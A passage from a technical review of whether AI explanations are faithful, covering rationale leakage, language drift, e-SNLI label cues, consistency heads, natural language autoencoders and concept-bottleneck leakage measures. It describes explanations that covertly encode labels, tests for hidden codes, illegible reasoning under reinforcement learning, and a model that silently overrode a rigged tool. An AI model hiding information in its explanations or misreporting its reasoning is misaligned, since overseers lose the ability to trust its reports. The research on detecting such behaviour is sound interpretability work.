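Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such cases Trojan explanations because the explanation carries information in a way its readers would not expect. A selector might encode the label in the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes. It might also select nothing useful for one class, so the predictor chooses that class by default.

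To see whether ordinary trained models contained such signals, researchers tried to predict each model's decisions from only the positions of its selected words. For the 2016 design, this worked 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%. On medical trial reports with three possible answers, it worked 33.5% of the time, no better than chance. Counts of punctuation marks, capitals and selected words also predicted the decision better when taken from the rationales than from the full documents. On the film reviews, the counts from the rationales were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those from the full text.

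These effects are modest, and Jacovi and Goldberg say they don't prove the predictor used the signals, because positive film reviews might simply put their verdicts in different places from negative ones. But they argue that nothing in the design prevents such use. A predictor that receives only the selected words is faithful by the usual definition, even if it uses nothing but their positions. Training the selector and predictor separately reduced the signal from positions on four of five datasets but did not remove it.

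Researchers have since tried having the two parts share an encoder or learn at different speeds. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that sharing an encoder has helped most, but it also cites work arguing that some of these methods aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still lists selecting "a specific kind of token" as a common fault of these models.

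### How to keep the text in English

Researchers who work on dialogue agents call the general problem language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) write in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that agents trained only to complete a task slowly lose the grammar and meaning of the language they started with. To counter this, they repeatedly copy the agent, train the copy on the task for a while, and then train the original to imitate the copy's output. In their experiments, this reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

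Another group of remedies, which includes explanation distillation, keeps a model's language close to the original. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measured the loss of grammatical form and meaning separately, and found that a KL penalty limited both. The models that best preserved meaning left the captioner unchanged, generated several captions, and learned only which one to send.

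The same problem occurs in language models that reason in text before answering. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training them on mathematical problems. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce a written solution, so it penalises departures from human language. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores only the final answer, so the reasoning is free to change, as the XBM's sentences are under $L_{\text{cls}}$. The paper reports that the reasoning of leading models has become less standard and occasionally illegible.

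Later text-explanation models avoid this pressure by not training the captioner. Cagliyan and colleagues criticise the XBM for using image features at every stage. Their text-only design was 76.9% accurate on the birds and 73.9% on ImageNet, against 81.0% and 67.8% for the XBM with BLIP, though their design used a newer and stronger captioner. They call it free of leakage by construction. The classifier does not see the image and the label loss does not change the captions, but a trained classifier can still exploit accidental patterns in the captions' wording. A frozen text source also does not guarantee readable text, as illustrated by the prompts Udo and Koshinaka used for their best result.

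The XBM's designers have also moved away from showing the label predictor the image. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, found that vision-language models often ignore the content of their own written reasoning when the image is available. Their solution computes one set of probabilities for the next word from the image and another from the reasoning, then multiplies the two.

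In *Relational Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) have an unmodified vision-language model list up to five relations in an image, such as "pancake is on plate", and rate the importance of each. The model then answers the question from these relations without the image, giving more weight to those it rated as important. Since nobody trains the model on the task, no label loss can corrupt its language.

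One test of this design swapped in unrelated relations, which is a better test than random tokens because the replacements are still fluent. On questions about everyday photographs, one relational model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 12.4%. The same vision-language model, using ordinary written reasoning and with access to the image, fell only from 52.0% to 26.1%. But a comparison model that listed isolated concepts and had no access to the image still scored 24.1% with unrelated concepts, so the image does not explain the whole difference. That model could presumably still score this well because some answers are easy to guess from the question.

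Removing the image also removes details that nobody wrote down. The same vision-language model scored 60.7% on these questions and 89.3% on MME, a broader set of visual tasks, when it answered directly from the photograph without written reasoning. When it had only the relations, its scores fell to 55.0% and 69.0%.

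## Can an explanation be fluent and still not say what drove the answer?

Frozen captioners and language penalties keep a model's text readable, but a readable explanation can still fail to give the reason for the answer. It may contain only the label, describe something else, or mix true statements with invented ones.

### Explanations that give the label away

Some of the clearest figures come from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected crowd workers' explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. One pair, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", was labelled a contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick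 means using one's hands.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It was right for 96.83% of the test sentence pairs. By Fano's inequality, the explanations must carry at least 1.35 of the 1.58 bits needed to choose among three equally common labels.

People wrote these explanations, and most were correct, but part of the information they carry about the label is in the phrasing rather than the reasons. Many workers used stock patterns. For neutral pairs they wrote "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". For entailment they joined the two sentences with "implies", and for contradiction they wrote that it can either be one or the other. Anyone who has seen a few of these can label "Just because it's a glorp doesn't mean it's a blick" as neutral without knowing what either noun means.

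Camburu and colleagues counted such explanations as uninformative. They searched the dataset for close matches to a list of templates and had workers rewrite the 11% that matched. *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on the same data, also drops any explanation that contains either sentence in full. These filters remove the emptiest cases but leave milder versions of the same patterns. One neutral explanation in the dataset reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", and one for entailment reads "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". In both, "does not imply" or "implies" is enough to give the label without the nouns, which give the reason. The 96.83% accuracy does not show how much the classifier relies on each. Replacing the nouns with nonsense words and retraining the classifier would show how much of the accuracy depends on phrasing.

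A good explanation can also fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and explains equally well why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A classifier that sees only the explanation has to guess between entailment and contradiction. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on how clearly the explanations indicate the label, which has little to do with how good the reasons are.

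Camburu and colleagues also trained one predict-then-explain model and two explain-then-predict models to write their own explanations. For the explain-then-predict models, the researchers trained the network that wrote the explanation separately from the classifier that read it. They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones.

| Model | Label accuracy | Explanations graded correct |
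|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, basic | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The first model's 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs that it had labelled correctly, so its explanations missed about two-thirds of the marks even when its answers were right. A version of this model without explanations reached 84.01% label accuracy, and someone who looked only at that measure might conclude that adding explanations had no drawback.

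The two explain-then-predict models are clearer evidence, because they predict the label from the explanation alone. Attention lets the network use individual words from the two input sentences as it writes the explanation. Adding it raised the share of correct explanations by 14 points but label accuracy by only 0.1 points. The 14-point gain is a rough estimate because it comes from only a hundred examples, but label accuracy barely reflected the improvement.

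The writer and the classifier never trained together, so a private code between them can't account for this. More likely, the writer learned which kind of phrase suits a pair of sentences but often completed it with a wrong or incomplete reason. One generated explanation gave only one of the three reasons for its label, and another had one wrong word. The classifier could still get the label from the rest of the sentence.

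Automatic comparison with human explanations did not reveal the problem either. On BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, the predict-then-explain model's text scored 22.40 against the human explanations, close to the 22.51 that human explanations scored against one another. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and relied on human grading.

They also found that correct explanations are much harder than correct labels to produce from superficial cues. Some words in the second sentence hint at the label, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which appear mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar model that had to write explanations got only 6.83 out of 100 right. A correct explanation is therefore fairly good evidence that a model took both sentences into account. The researchers argue that an explain-then-predict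 model gives more reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. That seems fair for the version with attention, but the support comes from the hand grading rather than from label accuracy, which was slightly higher in the model with the worst explanations.

An explanation that is adequate in one setting can also become uninformative in another. In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) replaced the first sentence of each pair with the photograph it originally described, and reused most of the old explanations. One photograph showed a man cooking, the second sentence said that an Asian man was cooking, and the explanation was "Cooking in his apartment is cooking". This made sense beside the original first sentence, which mentioned the apartment, but someone looking at the photograph learns from it only that the label is entailment.

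Among the correctly labeled pairs in a sample of 100, Do and colleagues judged 57% of the reused explanations relevant to the image, compared with 83.5% of the new explanations that workers wrote while looking at the photographs. The new explanations were also more specific, as in "There are no apples or oranges shown in the picture, only bananas." One of the models they describe predicts the label solely from its explanation, so even "cooking is cooking" can be enough for it to predict the right label.

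### Fluent prose about the wrong algorithm

An explanation that restates the label is at least about the right case. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, the model that misdescribed computer code wrote about a different case, even though the measurements meant to tie its text to the facts were nearly perfect.

The paper's models read a problem, write a rationale and then commit to a short claim, such as how the running time of a piece of code grows with its input. A program outside the model, such as a proof checker or a Go engine, supplies the correct answer. During training, a small linear classifier called the consistency head tries to predict that answer from the rationale. It doesn't use the words themselves. Its input is the average of the model's hidden states, the internal vectors computed at each position in the rationale. The training objective is

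$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{claim}}L_{\text{claim}}+\lambda_{\text{cons}}L_{\text{cons}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises poor predictions of the next word in the training text, $L_{\text{claim}}$ penalises wrong claims and $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises wrong answers from the head. The reasoning behind the last term is that a rationale can't explain a claim if its hidden states contain no information about it.

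The simplest experiment used artificial problems with eight possible underlying states, a template rationale for each and a two-layer network. Without the consistency loss, the model got every claim right, but the head recovered the answer from the rationale only 4.69% of the time. With the loss, and with the head reading only the rationale, both figures were 100%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model trained without the loss had learned to bypass its rationales.

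The 4.69% is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is below the 12.5% that guessing among eight states would give, and a head whose loss is left out of the objective presumably never learns, so the poor score may reflect an untrained classifier rather than an empty rationale. Training a new head on the frozen model would show which.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the models used their rationales. The researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced the rationale's hidden states after the first layer with those from a second problem, and recorded which problem's claim the model produced. The claim matched the second problem in 31% of 64 cases for the model without the consistency loss, and in 73% to 89% for the models with it. The first model evidently used its rationale somewhat, but far less than the others did, although all of them made correct claims.

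In the code experiment, the model made twelve claims about each piece of code, including its running time, memory use and type of algorithm. A network trained from scratch with the consistency loss averaged 98.6% on recovering these properties from the explanation's hidden states, against 28.6% without the loss. But the written explanations could still be wrong. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item, the model's claims were correct, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. Yet its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. Other explanations described a cipher as a search for palindromes and a test for prime numbers as binary search.

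To check whether a better language model would avoid this, the researchers compared two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. One copy had already learned English from ordinary text and the other started from scratch. The results for the twelve claims were:

| Starting point | Consistency loss | Properties recovered from hidden states | Correct claims | Word overlap with reference explanation |
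|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | yes | 100% | 98.3% | 0.294 |
| Pretrained | no | 18.5% | 98.3% | 0.296 |
| From scratch | yes | 100% | 98.3% | 0.286 |
| From scratch | no | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0.407 |

The claims were almost always right whether or not the head could recover them from the explanation, so their accuracy is not evidence about the hidden states. The hidden states are also not evidence about the quality of the prose, which was fluent in every version and no closer to the reference when the head recovered the claims perfectly. In the controlled comparison, the explanations gave the correct running time only about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

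The model reads the code before it writes the explanation, so the explanation's hidden states can hold information that its words leave out. For example, the hidden state at the word "sum" can encode that the code is a selection sort that runs in quadratic time. The consistency loss shapes that hidden state, but only $L_{\text{LM}}$ trains the model's choice of words. Raising $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ from 1 to 10,000 made no difference to the prose.

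Another version of the experiment supports this account. When the head received the model's probabilities for each word instead of its hidden states, the share of properties it recovered fell from 98.6% to 55.0%. When the researchers also removed the part of $L_{\text{LM}}$ that trains the explanation, the readable text disappeared, but the head still recovered 54.7%. In a simpler version with three claims, the share recovered rose from 69.7% to 80.8% when the readable text disappeared. This resembles the XBM's collapse into gibberish, except that the accuracy of the model's own claims also fell, from 100% to 10% in the three-claim version. These runs used an unusual way of splitting text into tokens that had garbled the output of other runs, and the researchers didn't repeat them with the standard one, so the exact scores for the text are uncertain.

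The paper arranges its tests as a ladder, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Test | What success supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | The model has the right answer | The rationale may be an afterthought |
| Can a head recover the answer from the rationale's hidden states? | The information is there | The model may not use it |
| Does the head's answer change when someone swaps the rationale? | The head depends on that passage | It may have learned only the templates |
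| Does replacing the hidden states change the claim? | The rationale's hidden states influence the claim | The effect needs careful comparison runs |

In an experiment with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, researchers paired valid proofs with rationales that called them faulty, and faulty proofs with rationales that approved them. A head trained on the rationales agreed with the rationale every time and with the proof's actual validity in 1% of cases. It had learned to follow the rationale, including when the rationale was false. Even the last test in the table concerns hidden states, so someone still has to compare the words with the code.

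In the code experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so the result can't show how often a model trained on correct explanations would go wrong in this way. It does show that tests of hidden states can give nearly perfect results when the written explanation is wrong. This is a workshop paper with small models, a few artificial templates and mostly single training runs, but the reason for the failure doesn't depend on model size, because a loss that never affects the choice of words can't make them true.

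### Describing an activation in words

The consistency head had to recover at most twelve properties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has tried a much harder target, a language model's activations. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that represents a piece of text the model processes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from those words. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

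In an NLA, reconstruction quality plays the role that accuracy plays in a text-explanation model. An NLA is not a text-explanation model in the sense used here, because the model under study produces its answers without the description. But the reconstructor, like a strict label predictor, sees only the text, so we can ask the same question about whether its success makes the text meaningful.

If $h$ is an activation, $z$ the verbalizer's description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared error

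$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.50 and the NLA an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

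The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict activations from descriptions. The verbalizer has to pick words, so it learns by reinforcement, receiving a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content.

They rely instead on how the two models are initialized. Both begin as copies of the model under study. Another Claude model read a large set of text snippets and wrote short summaries of what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to limit drift from the original language,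 raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, much as the XBM stayed accurate while writing gibberish.

### Checks for a hidden code

Readable descriptions could still carry a code in their punctuation or choice of synonyms. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, all of which preserve the meaning. These changes caused only small drops in reconstruction quality, measured by FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training.

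This is good evidence against a code in which "dax" stands for a cardinal, or a comma for a negative review, because a paraphrase would remove the comma and "dax" has no French translation. Compressing each description into two or three sentences did reduce the FVE substantially, as did making it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Both drops may have been larger late in training. The researchers point out that both kinds of rewriting remove information, so a drop was to be expected.

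That explanation is reasonable for the summaries, but the coherence result may have another cause. Removing contradictions made the activations harder to rebuild, even though two contradictory claims can't both be true. The rewriting may have removed some true claims, or the false claims may have been helping the reconstructor. For example, a description might name the wrong king whenever a passage concerns a certain dynasty, and the reconstructor could learn to treat that name as a sign of the dynasty. Paraphrase and translation would preserve this signal because the wrong king is part of the description's ordinary meaning.

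An experiment also provides direct evidence that the reconstructor interprets at least some words in their usual sense. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit, "habit" and carrots in the description with a mouse, a house and cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". However, the method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

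In a second test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often, and was more effective than a random change to the activation. This is the stronger of the two results because the edit changed the described incentive without naming the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setting through Anthropic's public interface.

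### True themes and invented details

A description can use words in their ordinary sense and still be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of an NLA description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about a passage's theme were right most often, followed by claims about names, then quotations and other details. Most false claims were related to the subject. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a historical source that the passage didn't include.

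As training went on, reconstruction (measured by FVE) improved, and the descriptions did better on tests of whether a reader could recover known facts from them, such as a user's occupation. Some of these gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions did not become more truthful, as the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and the writing got steadily worse.

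The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could detect false claims. Deleting a claim that describes the activation correctly should make the reconstruction worse, while deleting an invented one should make little difference. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the subject had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones, which fits the idea that a related falsehood can still carry useful information. The differences were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. Repetition was a better guide in practice, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

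All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. NLAs are interesting for their claims about what the model is thinking, but there is usually nothing to check those claims against. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming any important finding by other means.

An NLA's descriptions have sometimes helped researchers explain a model's behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. In another test, an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data that created it. Anthropic reports that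 the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The descriptions evidently contain real information about the model, even though no single claim in them should be trusted without checking.

### What happens when training starts from false descriptions

In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries that Claude wrote, so its later descriptions may make sense because of Claude's guesses rather than the reconstruction objective. Later in 2026, independent researchers tested this by changing the guesses. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 in Anthropic's run on the same model.

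First they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Then they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and in 0.6% after 200. Training for reconstruction therefore removes material that carries no information.

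In one experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. For a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed the craft had begun in Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions for 1,000 new passages into separate claims and score each for truth, with partial credit.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
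|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were still untrue. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of true claims fell by nearly two-thirds while reconstruction improved. An engineer who had only the FVE would have seen two successful training runs with nearly the same score.

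The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor relied mostly on a few correct words. Even when asked to invent everything, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and the last words strongly affect the activation at that point. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. In that case the descriptions would be a code made of readable but false English, as with the relabelled birds, where every cardinal is "black all over".

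These results may not carry over to larger models. The same researchers put the share of supported claims for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details, all well above their own 7.6%. Yet the Opus NLA had the lower FVE, 0.61 against their 0.70. Comparing FVE across models is risky, but if a better reconstruction meant a truer description, one would expect the Opus NLA to have the higher FVE. The researchers also found that truthfulness fell during training, while Anthropic found that it stayed about level. Their smaller model, smaller dataset and different judge could each explain the difference.

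### How much stricter is reconstruction than label accuracy?

Reconstruction does demand far more information than a label, which fits in a single token. For an activation, a standard result for normally distributed quantities gives a sense of scale. To describe one such quantity well enough to explain a fraction $F$ of its variance takes at least

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-F}$$

bits, or about 0.87 bits for $F=0.7$. If an activation varied equally in 100 independent directions, its description would need at least 87 bits. Real activations are less regular than this, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a bare label or a stock phrase wouldn't be enough. Text that never changed would score no better than guessing the average, which is why the sentence about Carthage disappeared.

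The verbalizer might get around this by copying the text it has to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw it quote whole sentences from the context. It can't copy many of the contexts in full, because they are longer than a description, which has fewer than 500 tokens. But 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle carry about 7,800 bits, so there would be plenty of room for a code.

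The relabelling argument still applies, because a one-to-one recoding of the descriptions would leave the FVE unchanged if the reconstructor first undid it. The warm start and the KL penalty make such a recoding less likely, as explanation distillation does for the XBM, but the reconstruction score can't confirm that they prevented it. The experiment with false summaries comes close to showing this in practice.

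A true description that allowed a perfect reconstruction still might not show what drove an answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. An activation at that point may well contain both numbers. A description would then have to include both to rebuild it, but that wouldn't show which one the model had used. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. To check this with a different method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced how strongly each internal feature affected the answer, and found that the model's own result had outweighed the tool's.

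## Which tests show whether concept scores mean what they say?

A concept score is easier to test than a written description of an activation, because anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has a yellow belly. But checking hundreds of concepts across thousands of photographs takes a lot of work, which label-free designs are meant to avoid. Some tests therefore work without concept labels, though they mostly show whether a list of concepts suits a dataset. Finding out what a particular score stands for usually requires labels or some way of changing the scores.

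### Tests without concept labels

Tapli and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before training a CBM. A vision-language model such as SAIL scores every concept on the list against an image, and the test keeps the 100 highest scores. A softmax turns these into shares $p_1,\dots,p_{100}$ that add up to 1, and the test computes their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j\ln p_j,$$

then averages it over all images. Entropy is low if an image matches a few concepts much better than the rest. If all 100 match equally well, it reaches its maximum, $\ln 100\approx 4.605$. Another version averages the scores within each class first, to check whether the concepts suit the classes as well as the images.

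| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Places365 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 3.077 | 4.305 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.505 | 4.491 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.566 | 4.553 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret: how many equally weighted concepts would have the same entropy. On ImageNet100 this is about 39 for the relevant list, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. The bird list consists of attributes that people chose and annotated, yet its figure is 74, against 95 for random strings. A designer who saw only the bird list's entropy of 4.305 might well conclude that the list was poor.

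The result also depends heavily on the vision-language model. Tapli and colleagues used SAIL for their main results because its similarity scores are more spread out than CLIP's. They report that other models also clearly separate relevant from irrelevant concepts, but in their own figures for CLIP and FLAIR, the relevant list scored worse than Roman law in four of six comparisons. On the birds, for example, CLIP gave 4.456 for the annotated attributes and 4.422 for Roman law, where lower is better. They warn that no single threshold works for every model.

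They also tried using entropy to clean up a list in which a quarter of the concepts were random strings. When they removed the concepts whose removal lowered entropy most, 17.9% were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Both figures are oddly low, since random removal should pick random strings about a quarter of the time.

Even with a suitable vision-language model, the test provides no information about a trained CBM, because it uses only the concept list, the images and the vision-language model. It also can't detect relabelling, because swapping two concept names after computing the scores leaves the entropy unchanged.

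A different approach limits how many concepts the label predictor can combine. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), who designed VLG-CBM, count the *effective concepts*, the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor, and compare models at the same count, such as five. This is a sensible response to the success of random concepts. It makes comparisons fairer because a label-free CBM with 30 weights per class can reconstruct the image network's activations more closely than one with five.

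A low count doesn't show that those five concepts mean anything, though. If the score for "pasta" is high for robins and low for every other bird, that score alone is enough to recognise a robin. The cap makes it harder to identify a class by combining many meaningless scores, but it can't prevent a single score from encoding the class.

### Tests with concept labels

Three invented models help to show what the label-based tests detect. Each one labels every bird correctly, and each has a different fault.

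- The *warbler model* is the one-concept CBM described earlier. It gives goldfinches 0.97 for "yellow belly" and yellow warblers 0.83, and its label predictor treats anything above 0.90 as a goldfinch.
- The *crest model* flags birds that have a crest or a red breast. Half of all birds have a crest and half have a red breast, independently of each other. Its red-breast score is always a correct 0 or 1. Its crest score is 0.9 for birds with a crest, 0.3 for birds with only a red breast and 0.1 for birds with neither. The label predictor ignores the red-breast score and flags every bird with a crest score above 0.2.
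- The *swapped model* does the same task with hard scores, but its "crest" score reports red breasts and its "red breast" score reports crests. It flags a bird if either score is 1.

Concept accuracy is the simplest test, and the swapped model fails it because only 50% of its scores are right. The warbler and crest models both get 100%, because all their scores are on the correct side of 0.5.

Concept accuracy can also be high for a detector that finds almost nothing. If three of ten concepts are present in each image, a detector that marks every concept absent is 70% accurate.

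Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage using surplus accuracy, which is the amount, if any, by which a CBM's accuracy exceeds that of the best predictor using the true concepts. The warbler model is 100% accurate, while that predictor does no better than chance, or 50%, so the surplus is $100-50=50$ points.

Kalampalikis and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, using eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". A linear predictor given the true concepts was 60.0% accurate, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points. When they restricted which concepts could influence which classes, accuracy fell to about 57% and the surplus fell to zero.

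That is good evidence that the ordinary CBM leaked, but a surplus of zero does not prove that the restricted model doesn't leak. Errors in detecting the concepts lower its accuracy, and a small amount of leakage could make up for part of that loss without lifting accuracy above 60%.

The measure also stops working when the concept list is complete. After the researchers added three concepts for the season in which people wear each item, the true concepts identified every class, so no model could exceed their accuracy. The baseline is also 100% for the birds with species-level attributes, but it depends on which annotations are treated as the truth. With the 37.5% baseline that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the annotators' records of individual photographs, the same CBM, which was 73.8% accurate, would have a surplus of 36 points.

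### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues compare how much information the scores and the true concepts contain. Let $c_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ its score and $y$ the label. Their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. It measures how much more a score reveals about the label than the true concept would, as a fraction of everything there is to know about the label. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. It first puts the information that two quantities share on a scale from 0 to 1,

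$$N(u,v)=\frac{I(u;v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}},$$

and then compares the scores with the true concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs.

In the crest model, three quarters of birds should be flagged, so $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a bird really has a crest removes 0.31 of those bits, whereas knowing the crest score removes all 0.81. The score's CTL is therefore $(0.81-0.31)/0.81\approx 0.62$. The red-breast score adds no information about the label beyond what the true concept provides, so its CTL is 0 and the average of the two is 0.31.

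For ICL, the true crest label gives no information about whether a bird has a red breast, because the two are independent. The crest score reveals the red breast only for the half of birds without a crest, so it gives 0.5 bits of information on average. The uncertainty is 1.5 bits for the crest score, which takes three values, and 1 bit for the red-breast score. The ICL is therefore $0.5/\sqrt{1.5\times 1}\approx 0.41$.

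In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, both scores were close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be, but an older measure, the oracle impurity score, was not. It uses a small network for each pair of concepts, trained to predict one concept's true value from the other's score. Its results varied so much between runs that it often couldn't distinguish a leaky model from a sound one.

Neither CTL nor ICL can detect swapped names. In the swapped model, a crest and a red breast are equally informative about the label, so the score called "crest" carries exactly as much information as a correct crest score would, and both measures are zero.

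Makonnen and colleagues instead measure what the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

To estimate this, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The leakage is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. For the warbler model, the first classifier can only guess, so its loss is $\ln 2$ nats, while the second's is zero. The leakage is therefore $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit. For the crest model, the true concepts determine the label, so both losses are zero and so is the measured leakage.

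Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the scores. The estimate generally fell as they reduced that amount, but how steadily it fell depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable results. Some estimates were negative, though a true quantity of information can't be, and the researchers attribute this to noise and limits of the implementation. A classifier with more inputs can also fit accidents in its training set and do worse on new data, which could push the estimate below zero. A small estimate on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't leak.

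### When the detector learned from other images or labels

Post-hoc CBMs often learn their concepts from images other than the task's own, or from a vision-language model's labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues have a measure for each case. They call a concept detector faithful if it predicts the true concepts on the task's own images as well as possible. This report uses "faithful" differently, because their measures evaluate the detector and not how the label predictor uses its scores.

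The shift measure applies when the images are different. A detector for "striped" may have learned from abstract patterns and then have to recognise a small striped square. The researchers train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from the network's activations. If $\varepsilon$ is its error rate, the measure is

$$\hat d\approx 2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

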